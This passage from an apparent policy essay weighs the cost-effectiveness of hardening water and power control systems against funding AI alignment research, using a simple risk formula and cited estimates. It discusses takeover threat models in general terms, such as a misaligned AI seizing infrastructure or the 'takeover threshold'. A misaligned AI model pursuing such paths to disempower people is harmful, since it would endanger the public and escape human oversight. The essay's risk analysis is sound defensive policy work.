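The ratio never drops below one, so at equal cost hardening can at most match alignment research, and only when every path needs infrastructure. Hardening looks worst where plants are already well protected, because a tenth of a small *q* is very little. The true value of *w* is also lower if an AI can switch to another path when one is blocked, since only paths without a substitute should count.

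Costs could still reverse the ranking, but nobody knows them. Suppose a $2 billion research programme would cut *p* by 10% and $20 billion of hardening would halve *q*. At constant returns, a 10% cut in *q* would cost a fifth as much as halving it, or $4 billion. Alignment research would then remove 18 times as much risk per dollar. With the other cost unchanged, hardening would be more cost-effective only if a 10% cut in *q* cost less than about $220 million, or if a 10% cut in *p* cost more than $36 billion.

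The share of paths that run through infrastructure, *w*, matters only when hardening is cheaper than alignment research. If cutting *p* by a tenth costs five times as much as cutting *q* by a tenth, and *q* is 0.5, hardening is more cost-effective once *w* exceeds one third. If it costs only twice as much, *w* has to exceed two thirds. Someone who thinks alignment research is nearly hopeless could therefore reasonably prefer hardening, but only if they also think a large share of the paths run through infrastructure.

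Hardening can also reduce the risk only so far. With the first set of values, perfect security at every plant would lower the risk from 9% to 8%, and alignment research that cut *p* by 11% would achieve the same reduction.

Gan estimates how much a large safety effort might achieve. His model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and he takes its risk levels from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, the modeled probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, a relative cut of 44%. In a more dangerous version, it falls from 75% to 51%, a relative cut of 32%. Cutting *p* by 32% to 44% would lower the 0.09 above by about 0.03 to 0.04, three or four times as much as perfect hardening would.

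The customers would give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of service, or nearly $9 billion for a company whose services are worth $50 billion a year. The result depends on Gan's assumptions about how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured, so it is better evidence about timing than about size. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later stage of development, which favours funding alignment research now.

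### The same reasoning for misuse

Two of the estimates in this comparison are different for people who misuse AI. They may be more likely than misaligned AI to attack infrastructure, because many hackers have no other way to cause mass harm. Alignment research is also less likely to affect them, because some use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Let *p*, the chance that people attempt a catastrophe with AI, stay at 0.1. If *w* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, the risk is 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.07. Suppose only a fifth of the attempts depend on models whose developers can still guard them. Research that would prevent a tenth of those attempts lowers *p* by 2%, and the risk by 0.0014. Hardening that cuts *q* by a tenth lowers the risk by 0.003. If the two cost the same, hardening reduces the risk about twice as much.

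With these values, hardening ranks above alignment research only if *w* is above one third. An analyst who thinks most catastrophic misuse would involve biological weapons would therefore favour alignment research, or more likely biosecurity. If half of the attempts depended on guarded models, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

At the earlier prices of $2 billion and $4 billion, hardening and alignment research are almost equally cost-effective. But those prices probably overstate the cost of hardening against ordinary human attackers, because the cheap measures often stop them.

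The formula also includes only catastrophes. Most misuse of industrial systems has caused local outages. Hardening prevents these, but a funder focused on human extinction would ignore them. If those outages are included, the case for hardening against misuse is considerably stronger.

### What the formula leaves out

Hardening a utility's plant against AI also protects it against ordinary criminals and equipment failures. If $4 billion of hardening saved $3 billion in ordinary losses, the net cost of reducing AI risk would be $1 billion, and alignment research would still be 4.5 times as cost-effective against misaligned AI. Ordinary savings would have to cover about 94% of the cost of hardening before it became more cost-effective than alignment research, which is possible for the cheapest measures. A measure that pays for itself by preventing ordinary outages reduces AI risk at no net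 cost, so a government should buy it whatever it thinks of alignment research.

Progress in hardening is also easier to measure than progress in alignment research. An inspector can count the controllers exposed to the internet or time a crew as it switches to manual operation, whereas researchers have no agreed way to test whether a very capable model shares its developers' aims. Waste is therefore easier to spot in industrial security, but that doesn't make the work more valuable. A programme could remove thousands of controllers from the internet without securing the few plants that a capable AI would need to compromise.

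Hardening may be most useful where alignment research fails. Suppose the research has an even chance of cutting *p* by 20% or doing nothing, so that its average benefit is still 0.009. A 10% cut in *q* removes 0.001 if the research fails, a quarter more than the 0.0008 it removes if the research succeeds. This advantage is modest in expected value, but a society that cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average would give it more weight.

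Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance AI's capabilities, and that outsiders find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. If some alignment research brings a dangerous system forward by months, that offsets part of the reduction in *p*. Badly chosen hardening can waste money or disrupt a plant, but it is unlikely to speed up AI development.

The value of a donation also depends on what others would have funded without it. If a charity buys a town a gateway that lasts ten years, and the town would have bought one itself in two, the donation adds only two years of protection. Donations to alignment research likewise add less when an AI company would have funded the work anyway because its customers want reliable models.

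### A philanthropist's dollar and a government's

For philanthropists, grantmakers' time may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers can find and vet projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruitment post has reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving's account of its own spending also names staff time as its main constraint.

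Skilled grantmakers can apparently still find good uses for more money in alignment research, which weakens the argument that the field already has enough. Small hardening projects are unattractive to these funders because vetting thousands of $20,000 packages would take far more time than vetting one research institute. A donor would therefore need an intermediary such as the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation.

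Philanthropists can get more from a dollar by influencing public spending than by buying equipment. If $1 million of policy research raised the chance of passing the $600 million water security bill by one percentage point, it would yield $6 million in expected funding. Work on standards and shared designs has similar leverage. Donated equipment has it mainly when it demonstrates something that others then copy.

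A government is already responsible for keeping water and power running, and it counts benefits that a donor worried about extinction would leave out. It can also require companies to harden their systems, at little cost to its own budget. Jackson also argues that resilience gives a country an advantage over others, because countries that lose less to AI accidents and attacks keep more of what AI earns them. A country that gains $100 billion from AI and loses $30 billion to disruption would end up behind one that gains $90 billion and loses $10 billion. This gives governments a reason to fund resilience even if they reject every scenario of AI takeover.

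Governments also have a strong reason to fund alignment research. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) summarises a calculation by the economist Charles Jones. US officials value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones therefore concludes that the US should spend between 1% and 8% of its GDP each year on reducing the existential risk from AI, or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, even without counting future generations.

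The calculation shows how much safety would be worth if money could buy it, but not how much safety each dollar buys. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* fears that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the risk worse. Even so, the lower end of Jones's range is more than 150 times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give worldwide in 2026, so governments could spend far more before reaching $100 billion a year.

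Legislatures rarely choose directly between hardening control systems and funding alignment research, because water grants and research grants come from separate budgets. Money saved by not replacing old controllers would not normally go to alignment researchers. A water official is more realistically choosing between a gateway and a new pipe or lower bills, and the cheap hardening measures compare well with both.

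### The case for resilience

*Building global resilience to AI risks*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes the fullest case for funding resilience. It describes three layers of defence. Prevention makes anyone less likely to deploy a dangerous AI system, response keeps such a system from gaining widespread power, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from permanently ending humanity's prospects. The charity wants funders to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI could disempower people. A power grid that an AI cannot easily seize would raise the threshold, at least for an AI that needed the grid.

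Its four reasons are that resilience still works after prevention has failed, that it protects against many threats at once, that few philanthropists fund it, and that it is probably easier than stopping companies and states from racing to deploy dangerous systems.

The first two reasons apply well to industrial systems. It is less clear that the work is neglected. Philanthropists give little to it, but utilities, governments and security companies spend billions on it. As for ease, each fix is simple, but thousands of owners have to make them. Persuading a handful of AI companies may be hard, but it involves far fewer organisations.

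Founders Pledge does not give control systems high priority. Its suggestions include ways to shut down a dangerous AI quickly, training officials to resist manipulation, keeping advanced AI out of critical infrastructure, and general disaster preparedness. It granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for research on how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. It made this choice with limited funds. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed just over $1 million to frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*.

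Official reports broadly support resilience but don't estimate its value per dollar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls resilience necessary, particularly when prevention is difficult, but cautions that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that known resilience funding was small compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems totalled at most £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The report also cites a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation for causes that include AI resilience. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists keeping AI models under human control as one of the programme's areas, so some of its resilience money will go to alignment research.

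### The case for putting alignment first

Alignment research addresses every way a misaligned AI could cause harm, while hardening addresses only harm that involves the hardened systems. Developers can also apply a successful training method to every copy of a model at almost no cost, but each plant needs its own wiring, testing and staff. The most capable AI systems, if researchers fail to align them, are also the most likely to defeat a plant's defences.

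Funding patterns also give donors a reason to favor alignment research. A town has its own reasons to protect its water, and a government can require it to. AI companies have commercial reasons to make models reliable and obedient in ordinary use, but weaker reasons to study dangers that would appear only in much more capable systems, or to publish results that would slow their products. Independent research on those dangers depends heavily on a few philanthropists.

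These arguments assume that alignment research can succeed and that companies will use its results. A good method does not lower *p* if companies ignore it because it is expensive. Someone who expects most of the harm from AI to come from misuse rather than misalignment has good reason to prioritize hardening over alignment research, and to spend the money on the most dangerous plants that are still easy to reach.

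Most advocates of resilience do not want it to replace alignment research. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a forum version of their paper, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues write that AGI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total, even though they favour spending the next dollar on preparation. Founders Pledge takes a similar position. Its guide, which Barnes (2024) introduced in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, covers both, and its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommends four organisations across resilience, government capacity, coordination between major players and technical safety research. The disagreement is about where the next dollar should go. For a philanthropist worried mainly about misaligned AI, alignment research is usually the better use of money,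 with policy work on infrastructure as a small second investment. A government can justify the cheap hardening measures by the ordinary outages they prevent, and fund alignment research from a different budget.
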